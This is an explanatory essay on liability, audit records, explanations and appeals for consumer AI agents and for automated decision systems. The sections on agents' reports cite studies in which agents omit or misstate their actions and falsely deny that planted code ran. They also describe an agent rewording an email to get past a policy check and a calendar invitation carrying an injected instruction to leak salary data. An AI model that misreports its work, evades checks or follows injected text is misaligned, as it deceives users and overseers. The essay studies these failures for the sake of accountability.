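American Express has announced more generous terms in *The next generation of commerce*. The company says it will cover mistaken purchases by agents registered with it, along with reasonable charges that result directly from the mistake. The planned scheme is for US cards only. The agent must have sent American Express the customer's confirmed request, and the customer must first try to return the purchase if possible. The company may reject claims based on subjective requests, such as one for the "best" hotel.

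The traveller's request for a Friday train would be specific enough. But the scheme compares the purchase with the request she confirmed, so she could lose if her agent had written "Saturday" in that request and she hadn't noticed.

### Who should pay?

In *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce*, Greenwood notes arguments for holding any of the parties responsible. The consumer gave the agent her payment details, the agent made the purchase, and the merchant already has duties to prevent fraud. Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), a founding work in the economics of law, offers a useful test by arguing that losses should fall on whoever could avoid them most cheaply. It also matters who can afford the losses that remain.

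| Party | What it can prevent | Ability to bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| User | Vague requests; errors that a prompt clearly shows | Poor, especially if £45 is her food money |
| Merchant | Confusing terms; malicious text on its own site; orders that break a signed limit | Good for large shops, poor for small ones |
| Payment firm | Payments above a limit or to suspicious accounts | Good, though it may pass the cost on to customers who don't use agents |
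| Developer | Misread requests; unclear prompts; weak defences against hidden text | Good for large companies, poor for small ones |

The developer is usually best placed to prevent an agent's mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a million purchases and gets 1% of them wrong, wasting £45 on each mistake. The total loss is £450,000, or 45p per purchase. If users bear it, 10,000 purchases each leave someone £45 worse off, and the developer suffers only when users notice the mistakes and leave. The developer could instead charge everyone 45p more per purchase and refund the mistakes. It would then have a direct reason to improve the agent, since halving the error rate would save it 22.5p per purchase.

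Users should still have some reason to be careful. If a clear prompt let them catch 76% of the mistakes, the best result in the prompt experiments, 14p worth of reading would save 34p per purchase. If they caught half as many, it would save 17p, which is barely worth the effort. A user who approved a clearly displayed error could reasonably bear part of the loss. UK banks can make customers pay the first £35 of some unauthorised payments. A similar charge might work here, with an exception for people who can't afford it.

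The merchant is least responsible when an order looks ordinary, but it can sometimes undo the mistake most cheaply. If the traveller cancels on Wednesday, the rail company may be able to resell her Saturday seat. A short cancellation period for agents' purchases would prevent many losses without anyone having to prove fault, though some people would use it because they had changed their minds.

Payment firms can't tell whether a user wanted one hotel room or two, so they can do little to prevent that sort of mistake. They are still well placed to compensate the user first, because she already has an account with her bank, while her agent's developer may be a small company abroad. The bank could refund her and then claim the money from the developer, much as a card company that pays a Section 75 claim can recover it from the seller. Freshfields warns that payment firms could face large losses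 if they had to reimburse agents' errors, and suggests that they negotiate with developers over how to share the risk.

On this basis, the user should get her money back if an agent exceeds its permission, disobeys a clear instruction or follows hidden text. The developer should normally bear the cost, unless the seller ignored a signed limit or the payment firm failed to enforce one. The developer of the traveller's agent should therefore pay for the Saturday ticket, because the agent misread the day and its prompt didn't let her catch the error.

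A refund scheme wouldn't help her companion, who hasn't bought anything. Data protection law lets people claim compensation for distress, but he would have to identify who was responsible for passing on his health details and prove that they broke the law.

Users should usually bear the loss when an agent makes a reasonable choice that they dislike. If a user asks for "a nice hotel" and the agent books a clean, well-reviewed one with curtains she finds ugly, a refund would make the developer responsible for her taste. The developer would probably then ask her to approve every detail, leaving her with the work she wanted the agent to do.

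## What records and explanations does a challenge need?

Someone who challenges an AI agent's action usually has to show what the user asked for, what the agent did and what anyone approved. Records made at the time can show all three. An agent's own account is much weaker evidence because agents omit most of their actions from their reports and sometimes misstate the rest.

### One ticket, seven stages

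Shi and DiFranzo split an agent's action into seven stages, from the permission behind it to any complaint about it. A complaint can fail if the records for just one stage are missing. The table applies the seven stages to the traveller's Saturday ticket. The last column gives the number of public documents, out of the 63 Shi and DiFranzo examined, that clearly showed how a system handled that stage.

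| Stage | What to store | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | The request for a Friday train in the traveller's own words; the card access she granted and when it ends | 17 |
| Action | The order the agent sent: route, date, price and fare type | 40 |
| Trace | The steps between the request and the order, including the one where Friday became Saturday | 37 |
| Checkpoint | The approval prompt exactly as it appeared, her answer, and the time of each | 6 |
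| Validation | What checked the order, what information it used and what it found | 4 |
| Recovery | Whether anyone can cancel the ticket, and until when | 2 |
| Contestation | Where to complain, the deadline, who decides, and the outcome | 1 |

The first two rows are enough to prove that something went wrong, because the traveller asked for Friday and the agent ordered Saturday. The trace helps establish who was at fault. If the agent misread her request, the developer is responsible, but if the rail company's website changed the date after the agent selected Friday, the rail company may be.

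If the developer argues that she approved the purchase, a checkpoint entry that reads "user approved" would support that claim. A copy of the prompt would help her case, because the prompt left out the date.

Validation means checking the result. Shi and DiFranzo call a check independent only if something other than the agent does it, or if it uses meaningfully different evidence. An agent that misread Friday as Saturday may well repeat the mistake when it checks its own order.

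For the action stage, far more documents clearly described the tools through which an agent acts ("tool mediation") than independent checks, recovery or complaints. Only the design framework by Alfrink and colleagues clearly described a way to challenge an action, and it isn't about a particular agent. Thirty documents clearly described effects on third parties, but few of these gave the people affected any procedure to follow.

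The counts don't show how common such safeguards are. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that described systems in detail, and one person did the main coding. Of the 63 documents, 46 were research papers, and there is little reason to explain a complaints process in a research paper. Also, 38 documents covered recovery only partly, and 28 covered contestation only partly.

The audit also measures what organisations publish, so it may miss safeguards that a company has never described. This limitation matters more for internal checks than for complaints processes, since people can't use a complaints process they can't find.

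### A minimum action record

An agent can log an action without recording enough detail for anyone to judge it. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent called a database but not what it requested or received. If a log omits a detail that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent followed the rule.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, finds this kind of gap in a draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. The draft sets a minimum of seven fields for an agent's audit log. These include the action requested but not the details that determine its effect, such as who receives an email. A log could record that the traveller's agent bought a ticket, omit the day of travel, and still meet this minimum.

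The record proposed below includes those details. It uses the hotel booking as its example because the booking also affects the traveller's companion. All the entries are invented.

| Field | Entry for the hotel booking | What the companion can see |
|---|---|---|
| Action number | K7Q2-94MX | All of it |
| Time | 1 December 2026, 19:42 | All of it |
| Who is responsible | The traveller; the developer; the agent's version | The developer's name |
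| Request | "Book a hotel for Friday for me and a companion" | Nothing |
| Permission | Read email; spend up to £150; ends 5 December | Any permission he gave |
| Action and details | Sent the booking form; list of boxes filled in | The boxes about him |
| Sources | The hotel's website; two emails | Where his details came from |
| Earlier attempts | One, stopped because the room cost too much | Nothing |
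| Approval | Copy of the prompt; approved after six seconds | Whether anyone asked him |
| Checks | Spending limit passed; no check for unnecessary personal details | The check on his details |
| Result | The hotel's confirmation number | All of it |
| Other people affected | One guest: date of birth, phone number, health information | All of it |
| How to undo it | Free cancellation until 3 December; ask the hotel to delete the health note | How to have the note deleted |
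| How to complain | The developer's contact details, the deadline and the progress of any complaint | All of it |

The "sources" field helps show whether hidden text misled the agent. Surapani and colleagues describe a calendar assistant that reads an invitation containing an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. A control blocks the attempt and records the rule it applied and the untrusted source of the instruction. The user can then review the refusal and confirm it or allow a narrower version of the action.

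An agent's earlier attempts matter because its final action can look innocent without them. In another example from Nian and colleagues, a policy check blocks an agent's email, so the agent changes the text, tries again and gets a person's approval. If the log contains only the second email, an auditor can't tell whether the agent fixed the problem or found a way around the check.

The action number is for people who have no account with the developer. Shi and DiFranzo argue that an affected person needs an action number to find the event without access to the user's agent or the full trace. The agent could put the number on the booking form, and the hotel could include it in any message to the companion. He could then quote it to the developer without knowing what the traveller typed.

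The number should be random, so that nobody can work out other people's numbers from it, and it shouldn't be enough on its own to open the record. Before showing him the record, the developer could send a code to the phone number on the form to confirm that he is the person concerned. This gives him somewhere to start, but only if the hotel contacts him.

### Who should write the record?

An agent shouldn't be the only source of evidence about itself. Zhao illustrates this with an invented firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends to outsiders. The agent's log contains a confirmation for one email to a press address, which someone gave in the agent's own chat window. But the firm's policy requires approval in a separate permission system, and that system's complete log for the period has no approval for the email. This one email is enough to show that the agent broke the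 policy.

Proving that the agent always followed the policy is harder because it requires evidence about every email. An auditor could compare the approvals with the log of a mail server that all outgoing email has to pass through. If a necessary record is missing, and no email has already disproved the claim, Zhao's verdict is "undecidable". A real complaint still has to be decided, and the organisation that was supposed to keep the record should usually lose, because otherwise companies would benefit from losing evidence.

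A hash chain can reveal later changes to a record. Each entry includes a short fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so if someone changes an old entry, the fingerprint in the next one no longer matches. Nian and colleagues found that checking actions in advance and keeping tamper-evident records added a median delay of only 8.3 milliseconds, so speed is not a good reason to omit these safeguards.

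But a hash chain can't reveal an action that the agent never logged. Finding such an action requires a second record kept by someone else, such as the rail company's list of orders or the bank's list of payments. The records are easier to match if each organisation stores the same number for an action. Surapani and colleagues report that most current methods for tracing an agent's actions work within one organisation and fail when a task crosses into another. A refund dispute between the traveller's agent and the rail company's agent crosses organisations in this way.

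The law may not fill these gaps. From December 2027, the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems listed in its Annex III to log events automatically, but Zhao points out that it doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### Different views of the same record

A full trace of the hotel booking might run to hundreds of steps and include other people's emails. Few users would read it, and the companion has no right to most of it. Shi and DiFranzo therefore recommend several views of one underlying record, all with the same action number to keep them consistent.

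The traveller needs to know the important steps, the current state of the booking and what she can still change. A reviewer needs the evidence about the disputed action, including the prompt and the rule the agent applied. An auditor looks for patterns across thousands of bookings, such as how often agents fill in optional health boxes, and needs software versions and failed checks more than names. The companion needs to know what the agent shared about him, who is responsible and how to get the information deleted.

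Keeping these records creates a privacy problem. If the trace contains the health note, the developer holds another copy of the information that the companion wants deleted. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log is also an attractive target for attackers. The minimum record reduces these risks by storing "health information" instead of the note itself. Replacing a personal detail such as a date of birth with a simple fingerprint may not hide it, because a century contains only about 36,500 possible dates and a computer can quickly try them all.

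Deleting everything after a few weeks would protect privacy but defeat many complaints. Visa's rules preserve order confirmations for 120 days, but even that would be too short for a companion who learns about the health note six months later. Shi and DiFranzo suggest setting retention periods by type of action and preserving the relevant evidence once a dispute begins. Developers could delete the full trace after a few months unless someone complains. They could keep the much smaller record for as long as a court claim is possible, which is six years for most contract claims in England.

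Developers can reasonably object to publishing a full trace on trade secret grounds, because it could reveal their instructions to the model and how their checks work. This objection is weak for the minimum record, since the date of a booking and the text of a prompt reveal little about how the model works, and the traveller has already seen the prompt. An independent reviewer could examine the rest of the evidence privately, as EU courts and data protection authorities already can.

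### Which explanations help?

An explanation is useful for a challenge if it gives the person a fact to check. A traveller who is told "We refused because your train ran on Saturday" may be able to disprove that, whereas "Your request does not meet our policy" gives her nothing to dispute.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have changed the outcome, such as "we would have paid if your train had not run". If her train never ran, this reveals the mistake too. Huang and Grote examine how well counterfactuals work for three kinds of complaint:

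- **Discrimination.** A counterfactual that changes only the applicant's race is strong evidence that anyone can understand.
- **An unusual case.** A model predicts that a man is at high risk of chronic fatigue and would not have done so if he weren't vegan. Vegans often get too little iron, but he has thalassaemia, a blood condition that tends to cause too much. The counterfactual helps him only if he knows enough medicine to see the mistake.
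- **Wrong data.** A bank refuses a mortgage because its figure for the applicant's debts is out of date. A counterfactual about her debts would reveal this, but one about her savings would not. Showing her the data and asking whether it is correct would be simpler and more reliable.

Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, and testing them all takes a lot of work. For example, a model might reject a woman who isn't white, and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were changed, but select her for an interview if both were changed. With $n$ characteristics that should not affect the decision, there are $2^n - 1$ combinations to test, or 31 if $n = 5$.

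Huang and Grote would let people ask the model a limited number of their own "what if" questions, with help from a case worker who knows what to ask. They limit the number because unlimited questions might let someone copy the model or infer other people's data. Case workers also cost money, so providing one makes more sense for a mortgage decision than for a £45 ticket.

"What if" questions are harder to use with agents, whose answers can vary between attempts. Suppose the rail company's agent refuses the traveller's request in six runs out of ten. If she changes one detail and gets a refund on the next run, that proves little, because she had a 40% chance of getting one anyway. The company would have to run both versions of the request many times to tell whether the detail mattered.

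### Enough to start a review, or enough to reverse a decision

The table applies Huang and Grote's triggering standard, a serious possibility of error, to the traveller's case, alongside the stronger evidence needed for redress.

| Complaint | Enough to start a review | Enough for redress |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong ticket | A request for Friday and a confirmation for Saturday | A copy of the prompt, which left out the date |
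| Refused refund | A refusal that gives the wrong train or fare | Proof of the right train or fare, if the rules then require a refund |
| Health note | A hotel form with details the companion never supplied | A record that the agent took the note from an email without his permission |

The person complaining shouldn't have to produce the evidence in the last column. Much of it is in the developer's or rail company's files, and the reviewer should find it.

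Freiesleben and colleagues argued in May 2026 that explainability alone doesn't make a decision contestable. Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan, and a counterfactual explanation shows that it would have lent to an almost identical applicant. If both deserve the same answer, the bank's model is wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be lending to the other applicant. Sometimes both decisions are correct, for example if the refused applicant is 17 and the other is 18, and only the 18-year-old can legally borrow.

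This is a strong argument against reversing a decision because of a counterfactual. It is a weaker argument against starting a review, because unexplained different outcomes for two nearly identical applicants are a good reason to look at the file. It also doesn't cover discrimination, where the counterfactual may show that the organisation used a characteristic it should have ignored.

Freiesleben and colleagues think that disagreement between equally good models is better evidence. Suppose a bank could have used any of ten such models, and six would refuse an applicant while four would lend. If lending is right, six models are wrong, and if refusing is right, four are wrong. A model picked at random therefore has at least a 40% chance of being wrong about her. In general, if the data about her is correct, the chance of error is at least

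$$\theta = \min(\text{share of models that approve},\ \text{share that refuse})$$

This figure cannot exceed 50%, so it can't by itself prove that a refusal is more likely to be wrong than right. It is better used to prompt a human review than to reverse the decision automatically.

The disagreement test has an easier version for agents. The rail company could run the traveller's request ten times and send it to a human if the answers differ. Repeating the request would miss mistakes the agent makes every time, so ten refusals wouldn't prove the refusal was right. The test also works only if the company has kept the original information and can still run the same version of the agent.

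Freiesleben and colleagues accept that training extra models and letting people query them could be expensive and expose company secrets, but argue that the right to contest a decision may be meaningless without such evidence. They add that an organisation that can't provide it should perhaps not automate the decision.

### Can agents report what they did?

The simplest way to find out what an agent did is to ask it, but the answer may be incomplete. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the final reports in thousands of real coding sessions with logs of the agents' actions. The reports referred to about one action in eleven, and another language model, given only the reports, could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the logs. These omissions don't mean the reports were misleading, since a good summary leaves out most routine steps, but the reports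 can't replace the log.

The reports also tended to resemble the agent's original plan more closely as its actions departed from that plan. This is worrying because complaints are often about those departures.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many of the agents' claims were false, using an AI judge, but dropped the measure because the judge was too lenient. A person checked a sample by hand and found 63 claims that the log didn't support. The judge accepted 37 of them. A company that uses one AI system to check another's account could easily have the same problem.

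Agents may also leave important information out of their reports. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) examined 62 trials in which planted code ran on the agent's computer. Agents expressed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 trials, but mentioned the security problem in only 13 final reports. In some reports, agents falsely denied that the code had run. Separate file logs kept the evidence even when agents had deleted or overwritten the file the code left behind.

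In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user-reported failures, agents misstated what they had done in 679 cases (10.3%). *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 20,574 coding sessions, in which inaccurate reports made up about 23% of the episodes where an agent departed from what the developer wanted. Both figures are shares of known problems, so they don't show how often agents misreport ordinary tasks. Most of this research is about coding, and shopping agents may do better or worse.

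An agent's report can be wrong even if the task succeeds, as *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) points out. An agent might book the right train but wrongly tell its user that the ticket is refundable. She would discover the mistake only when she tried to cancel.

### Can they explain why?

An agent's reasons are harder to check than its actions, because no log records them. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) uses a test that adds a detail to a request and checks whether the decision changes. The model's explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what affected the decision, if it mentions a detail that changed the decision or leaves out one that didn't.

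For example, the rail company could test the agent's explanations by adding "I travel with you every week" to a refund request and checking whether the decision changes. The explanation should mention the customer's weekly travel if it changed the decision, and leave it out otherwise.

Larger models seem to explain themselves better. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to make a small edit to a text that would change their own answer about it, then tested whether the edit worked. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. The models came from the older Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, and the tasks were simple, such as judging whether a film review was positive. Today's best models may do much better, but an agent's decision to refuse a refund is also more complicated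 than these tasks.

The same study suggests that reviewers who judge explanations by how reasonable they sound may prefer less accurate ones. When the researchers told models to identify their reasons before editing the text, the edits matched human reasoning more closely but were less likely to change the model's answer.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that asking a model for an explanation may change how it reaches its answer, so a rerun with explanations switched on may not reproduce the original decision. The paper also argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit models' explanations of themselves. Passing or failing such a test is therefore weaker evidence about an explanation than it seems.

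A reviewer should treat an agent's explanation as a lead. If the traveller's agent says that it misread Friday as Saturday, that is enough to start a review. If the rail company's agent says that it considered all her evidence, the company shouldn't be able to reject her complaint on that basis, because such a statement is easy to produce and may be false.

*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) proposes making explanations more reliable by requiring every positive claim about what the agent did or knew to point to an entry in the trace. For example, the claim "The agent checked whether the train ran" would need a link to the search and its result. A reviewer could then see whether the agent looked and whether what it found was correct, though the link can't prove that the result determined the decision.

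## Do appeals correct wrong decisions?

Appeals correct many of the wrong decisions that people challenge, but few wrong decisions overall, because most people never appeal. Consumer agents are too new to have much of a record, so the best evidence comes from the older systems that health insurers, social media platforms and benefit agencies use to make millions of decisions.

### Health insurance

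Many US insurers require a patient's doctor to get approval before an expensive treatment. Staff make some of these decisions, and insurers increasingly use AI to review the requests. In Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the public scheme for older and disabled Americans, insurers decided 52.8 million requests in 2024 and wholly or partly refused 4.1 million, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of the refusals. Insurers wholly or partly reversed 80.7% of the refusals appealed, or about 380,000, and the other 3.7 million refusals stood.

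People appeal far less often when the dispute is about the bill for treatment they have already had. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026) covers plans that people buy for themselves on the federal website HealthCare.gov. Insurers refused about 85 million claims for care from doctors and hospitals in their own networks. Patients appealed about 263,000 of these refusals, or 0.3%, and insurers reversed about a third of those, or roughly one in a thousand of all refusals. Some of the other claims were still paid, because a clinic can correct a form and submit it as a new claim.

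Patients who lose can often take the case to an outside reviewer, but only about 4% did. Many don't know they can. In a 2023 KFF survey, 40% of insured adults believed they had a legal right to an outside appeal and 51% weren't sure. Among people with Marketplace plans, only 34% knew. Doctors may also help explain the gap in take-up between the two schemes, because they can appeal on a patient's behalf and have a reason to do so when they are waiting to give the treatment.

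The newest figures cover 2025 and only the largest insurers. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid plans for people on low incomes, and 43% in Marketplace plans. The 67% leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, so it doesn't show a fall from 80.7%. In Medicare Advantage, unlike in the other two, a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer rejects the appeal. A US government watchdog has suggested that this makes insurers review their own refusals more carefully at the first appeal.

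Even a successful appeal takes time. An insurer has up to 30 days to decide a standard appeal about care the patient is still waiting for.

### Content moderation

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) lets people complain to a platform, free of charge, when it removes their post, restricts their account or leaves up something they reported. Most of the original decisions are automated. Facebook removed 23.8 million ordinary posts and other items in the EU in the first half of 2025, 81% of them automatically, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025).

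The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports that people challenged 165 million decisions in the complaint system's first two years and that platforms reversed 30% of them. Maynard, in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, found a higher reversal rate in more recent filings. The large platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 showed 45.3 million decided complaints, 39.1% of which led to reversals. Google Search reported another 17.8 million complaints but no outcomes.

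Calculating take-up also requires the number of decisions that people could have challenged. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compiles those numbers and shows that platforms often report two different ones. In its transparency report, TikTok reported 259 million actions taken on its own initiative, but in the EU's public database it reported 169 million. The table combines these counts with Maynard's and puts them beside the insurance figures.

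| System | Unfavourable decisions | Share appealed | Reversed, of those appealed | Reversed, of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 4.1 million | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Marketplace plans, 2024 | 85 million | 0.3% | 34% | 0.1% |
| TikTok in the EU, late 2025 | 169–259 million | 6–9% | 46.2% | 3–4% |
| YouTube in the EU, late 2025 | 49–78 million | 9–14% | 9.6% | 1% |

The platform shares are rough and probably a little high, because some complaints are about posts that the platform left up. Complaining about a removed video takes a minute or two, which may be why more people do it than contest a medical bill. But YouTube suspended 1.5 million users in those six months for complaints it considered plainly unfounded.

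Anyone who loses an internal complaint can go to one of several independent dispute bodies at little or no charge. Maynard counts only 14,989 such disputes in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints. Platforms lost 85.5% of the disputes that reached a decision.

Many of the platforms' losses were defaults, which makes them weaker evidence of wrong decisions. The *Transparency Report* (2026) from Appeals Centre Europe, one of the dispute bodies, covers about 10,300 decisions in the year to March 2026. In 72% of them, the platform never supplied the disputed content, so the user won automatically. When the centre could see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59% of the time. It received more than 5,000 eligible disputes over suspended accounts but could review fewer than 150. Decisions took 65 days on average.

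Winning doesn't guarantee a correction either, because platforms don't have to comply with these bodies' decisions. Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work at another of these bodies, User Rights, report its figures in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. TikTok's final handling of the content matched the body's view in nearly 90% of cases, and Meta's in about 13%. The person complaining got what they wanted in 69% of TikTok cases and under 7% of Meta cases.

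### Robodebt and MiDAS

From 2015, an Australian government scheme called Robodebt used software to accuse people of claiming too much in benefits. The software took a person's income for the year from tax records, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a man earned \$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost his job and correctly reported no income while on benefits. The software would assign him an income of \$1,000 in every fortnight and flag him for hiding earnings while unemployed.

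The scheme raised an estimated \$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*, an Australian Senate committee report. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people for almost \$752 million, often through private debt collectors.

These people could appeal to a tribunal, but it dealt with only 0.05% of the unlawful debts (University of Sydney, 2023). More people asked the benefits agency itself to look again, so the share who objected in some way was higher. The number at the tribunal is still remarkably low given what was at stake. The debts could damage people's credit ratings and keep them out of professions such as law, and some people killed themselves. The university attributes the low number to benefit recipients' high rates of poverty, illness and disability, and to the stigma they face.

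In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in one appeal that averaging income in this way was unlawful, according to The Canberra Times. The government neither challenged his ruling in court nor applied it to anybody else, and the tribunal didn't publish decisions of that kind, so other people with the same kind of debt had no way to learn of it. The software went on producing debts for more than two and a half years after his ruling. The scheme ended only in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019, according to the *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

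Michigan had a similar disaster with MiDAS, a system that began deciding in October 2013 whether people had claimed unemployment benefit fraudulently. The penalty was four times the money, plus interest. People had 30 days to appeal, but many notices went to online accounts that their owners had stopped checking once they were back at work. The state later reviewed its fraud findings from those two years:

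- The computer had made 40,195 on its own, and 85% of them were wrong.
- Staff had played some part in another 22,589, and 44% of those were wrong.

Michigan stopped making fully automated findings in 2015, after people it had accused sued. In 2022 it agreed to pay \$20 million in compensation. People could appeal throughout, but appeals did not correct tens of thousands of false accusations.

### Why the reversal rate is not the error rate

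If insurers reverse 80% of appealed refusals, the share of all refusals that are wrong may still be lower, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a good case. KFF adds that insurers refuse some requests because a document is missing, then approve them once the doctor sends it. In those cases, the first decision may have been reasonable on the evidence available.

The reversal rate, the share of appeals that succeed, is a poor measure of how many decisions are wrong. In an invented example, a company's system makes 100,000 decisions, of which 4,000 are wrong. Of the people it wronged, 5%, or 200, appeal, and 70% of those win, so the company corrects 140 errors and leaves 3,860 in place. Another 100 people appeal against correct decisions, and 10 of them win. The company has now reversed 150 of 300 decisions appealed, so it reports a reversal rate of 50%, while its error rate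 is 4%.

A much worse system could produce the same report. If 10,000 decisions were wrong and only 2% of the people affected appealed, there would again be 200 good appeals, 140 corrections and a 50% reversal rate, but 9,860 errors would go uncorrected.

If a share $a$ of the people wronged appeal and a share $w$ of those appeals succeed, appeals correct $a \times w$ of all errors. In the first example that is $0.05 \times 0.70 = 3.5\%$. Reviewers who caught every error appealed to them would raise it only to 5%. To correct half of all errors with the same reviewers, the company would need 71% of the people it wronged to appeal. The appeal rates in all the systems above are far below that.

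TikTok looks less accurate than YouTube by its reversal rate but more accurate by its estimated precision. TikTok reversed 46.2% of the decisions people complained about, nearly five times YouTube's 9.6%. Platforms also have to estimate their precision, meaning the share of automatic removals that really did break the rules. TikTok estimated 97.6%, and YouTube estimated 86.4% for users' content. Neither estimate is especially trustworthy, since the platforms assess themselves and Trujillo and colleagues found faults in every platform's reporting.

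Reversals can still prove something, as Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison (2026), in *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, point out. They work at Meta, and their paper is theoretical. Each genuine reversal is an error that the platform has admitted, so the number of reversals is a minimum for the number of errors, whoever chose to appeal. Let $D$ be the number of removals, $R$ the number reversed, and $\varepsilon$ the share of reversals that were not real admissions of error, such as goodwill gestures. If the platform promised in advance that no more than a share $b$ of its removals would be wrong, it has broken the promise when

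$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)R}{D} > b$$

In one example, a platform that promises an error rate of at most 3% makes a million removals and reverses 47,000 of them, or 4.7%. To deny that it exceeded the promised rate, the platform would have to argue that more than 36% of those reversals were not real admissions of error.

TikTok's reversals come to about 3–4% of its reported actions, while its precision figure implies that 2.4% of automatic removals were wrong. This mismatch is worth an inspector's attention, but it doesn't prove that the report is false, because the complaints may cover other kinds of decision or an earlier period. Agarwal and colleagues advise checking for that first.

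The test can establish only a minimum error rate. In the invented example, 150 reversals prove that the error rate is at least about 0.15%, but the true rate is 4%. A company could also pass the test more easily by granting fewer appeals.

### Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

The example assumed that reviewers uphold 70% of good appeals. The actual rate depends on whether reviewers can recognize a wrong automated decision, and experiments on this have produced conflicting results.

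In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside ratings they believed came from an AI. The researchers had made some of the ratings wrong on purpose.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

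Even the experts missed more than half of the AI's errors. The company's 200 good appeals would produce 91 corrections if its reviewers did as well as the experts, and 40 if they did as well as the beginners.

Appeals may go better than this, since a reviewer knows that somebody has objected and often has new evidence. A technical fault in Pennsylvania suggests that such evidence matters. Staff on a child welfare hotline used a computer's risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and for a time the fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones, even though overruling a score could require a supervisor's approval. Besides the score, they had the caller's account and the family's records.

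It is also unclear whether machines are the problem. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports experiments in which people in the Netherlands received identical advice, labelled as coming from either an algorithm or a human expert. In the first two experiments, with 1,509 people in total, participants were no more inclined to follow the advice when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. So a reviewer may defer to the existing decision, whoever or whatever made it, and replacing the rail company's agent with a clerk wouldn't necessarily make the traveller's appeal easier to win.

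None of these experiments tested a real appeals desk, where a reviewer may have hundreds of similar files to clear and can become as inattentive as users do with approval prompts. In MiDAS, even findings in which staff took part were wrong 44% of the time. That was about half the error rate of findings the computer made alone, though the two groups of cases may have differed.

### Does a chance to appeal make decisions seem fairer?

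Part of the value of an appeal is being heard. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) draws on decades of research on procedural justice to argue that people accept even unfavourable decisions more readily when they get reasons they can follow and a credible review. He ran no experiment to test this.

*Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (Lind, Kanfer and Earley, 1990) reports a classic experiment in which 179 students were set work targets. Some could give their opinion before the target was fixed, some only afterwards, when it could no longer change anything, and some not at all. Students who spoke beforehand thought the procedure fairest, but those who spoke too late to change the target still thought it fairer than those who never spoke did.

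Results for automated decisions are mixed. Yurrita and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, asked 267 people to judge an invented loan decision. Being able to contest it made the procedure seem fairer, but adding human oversight made no detectable difference. Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"*, tested several kinds of appeal on people facing an unfavourable social media decision. None made the decision seem fairer than having no appeal. Many participants used their appeals to object to automated moderation itself or to its inconsistency, which no ruling on a single post could fix.

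Feeling heard is a benefit, and people who have lost money deserve at least that. But if their sense of fairness doesn't depend on the outcome, a company may be tempted to keep an appeals process that satisfies customers while correcting almost nothing. Satisfaction surveys are therefore poor evidence that appeals correct wrong decisions.

### Can a few appeals fix the problem for everyone?

On these figures, appeals are a weak safeguard for the average person. The best reply is that counting individual corrections leaves out the wider benefits of appeals. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that a challenge to one decision can uncover systemic errors, and correcting those helps people who never complained.

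A simple calculation supports this reply. Suppose 2,500 of the company's 4,000 errors have the same cause, such as misreading one type of fare. About 88 of the 140 successful appeals would involve that fare, and anyone who reads the files should notice the pattern. Fixing the fault and reopening the affected cases would correct 2,500 errors, about 18 times as many as the appeals alone.

Real appeals do show patterns of this kind. Appeals Centre Europe disagreed with platforms in 70% of the cases it reviewed where they had left up content reported as hate speech, and in 65% of those where they had removed posts under their rules on restricted goods. These are selected cases, so the percentages are weak evidence about moderation as a whole, but they are a good guide to which rules a platform should check first. The Uber drivers' complaints even led to the end of the practice itself.

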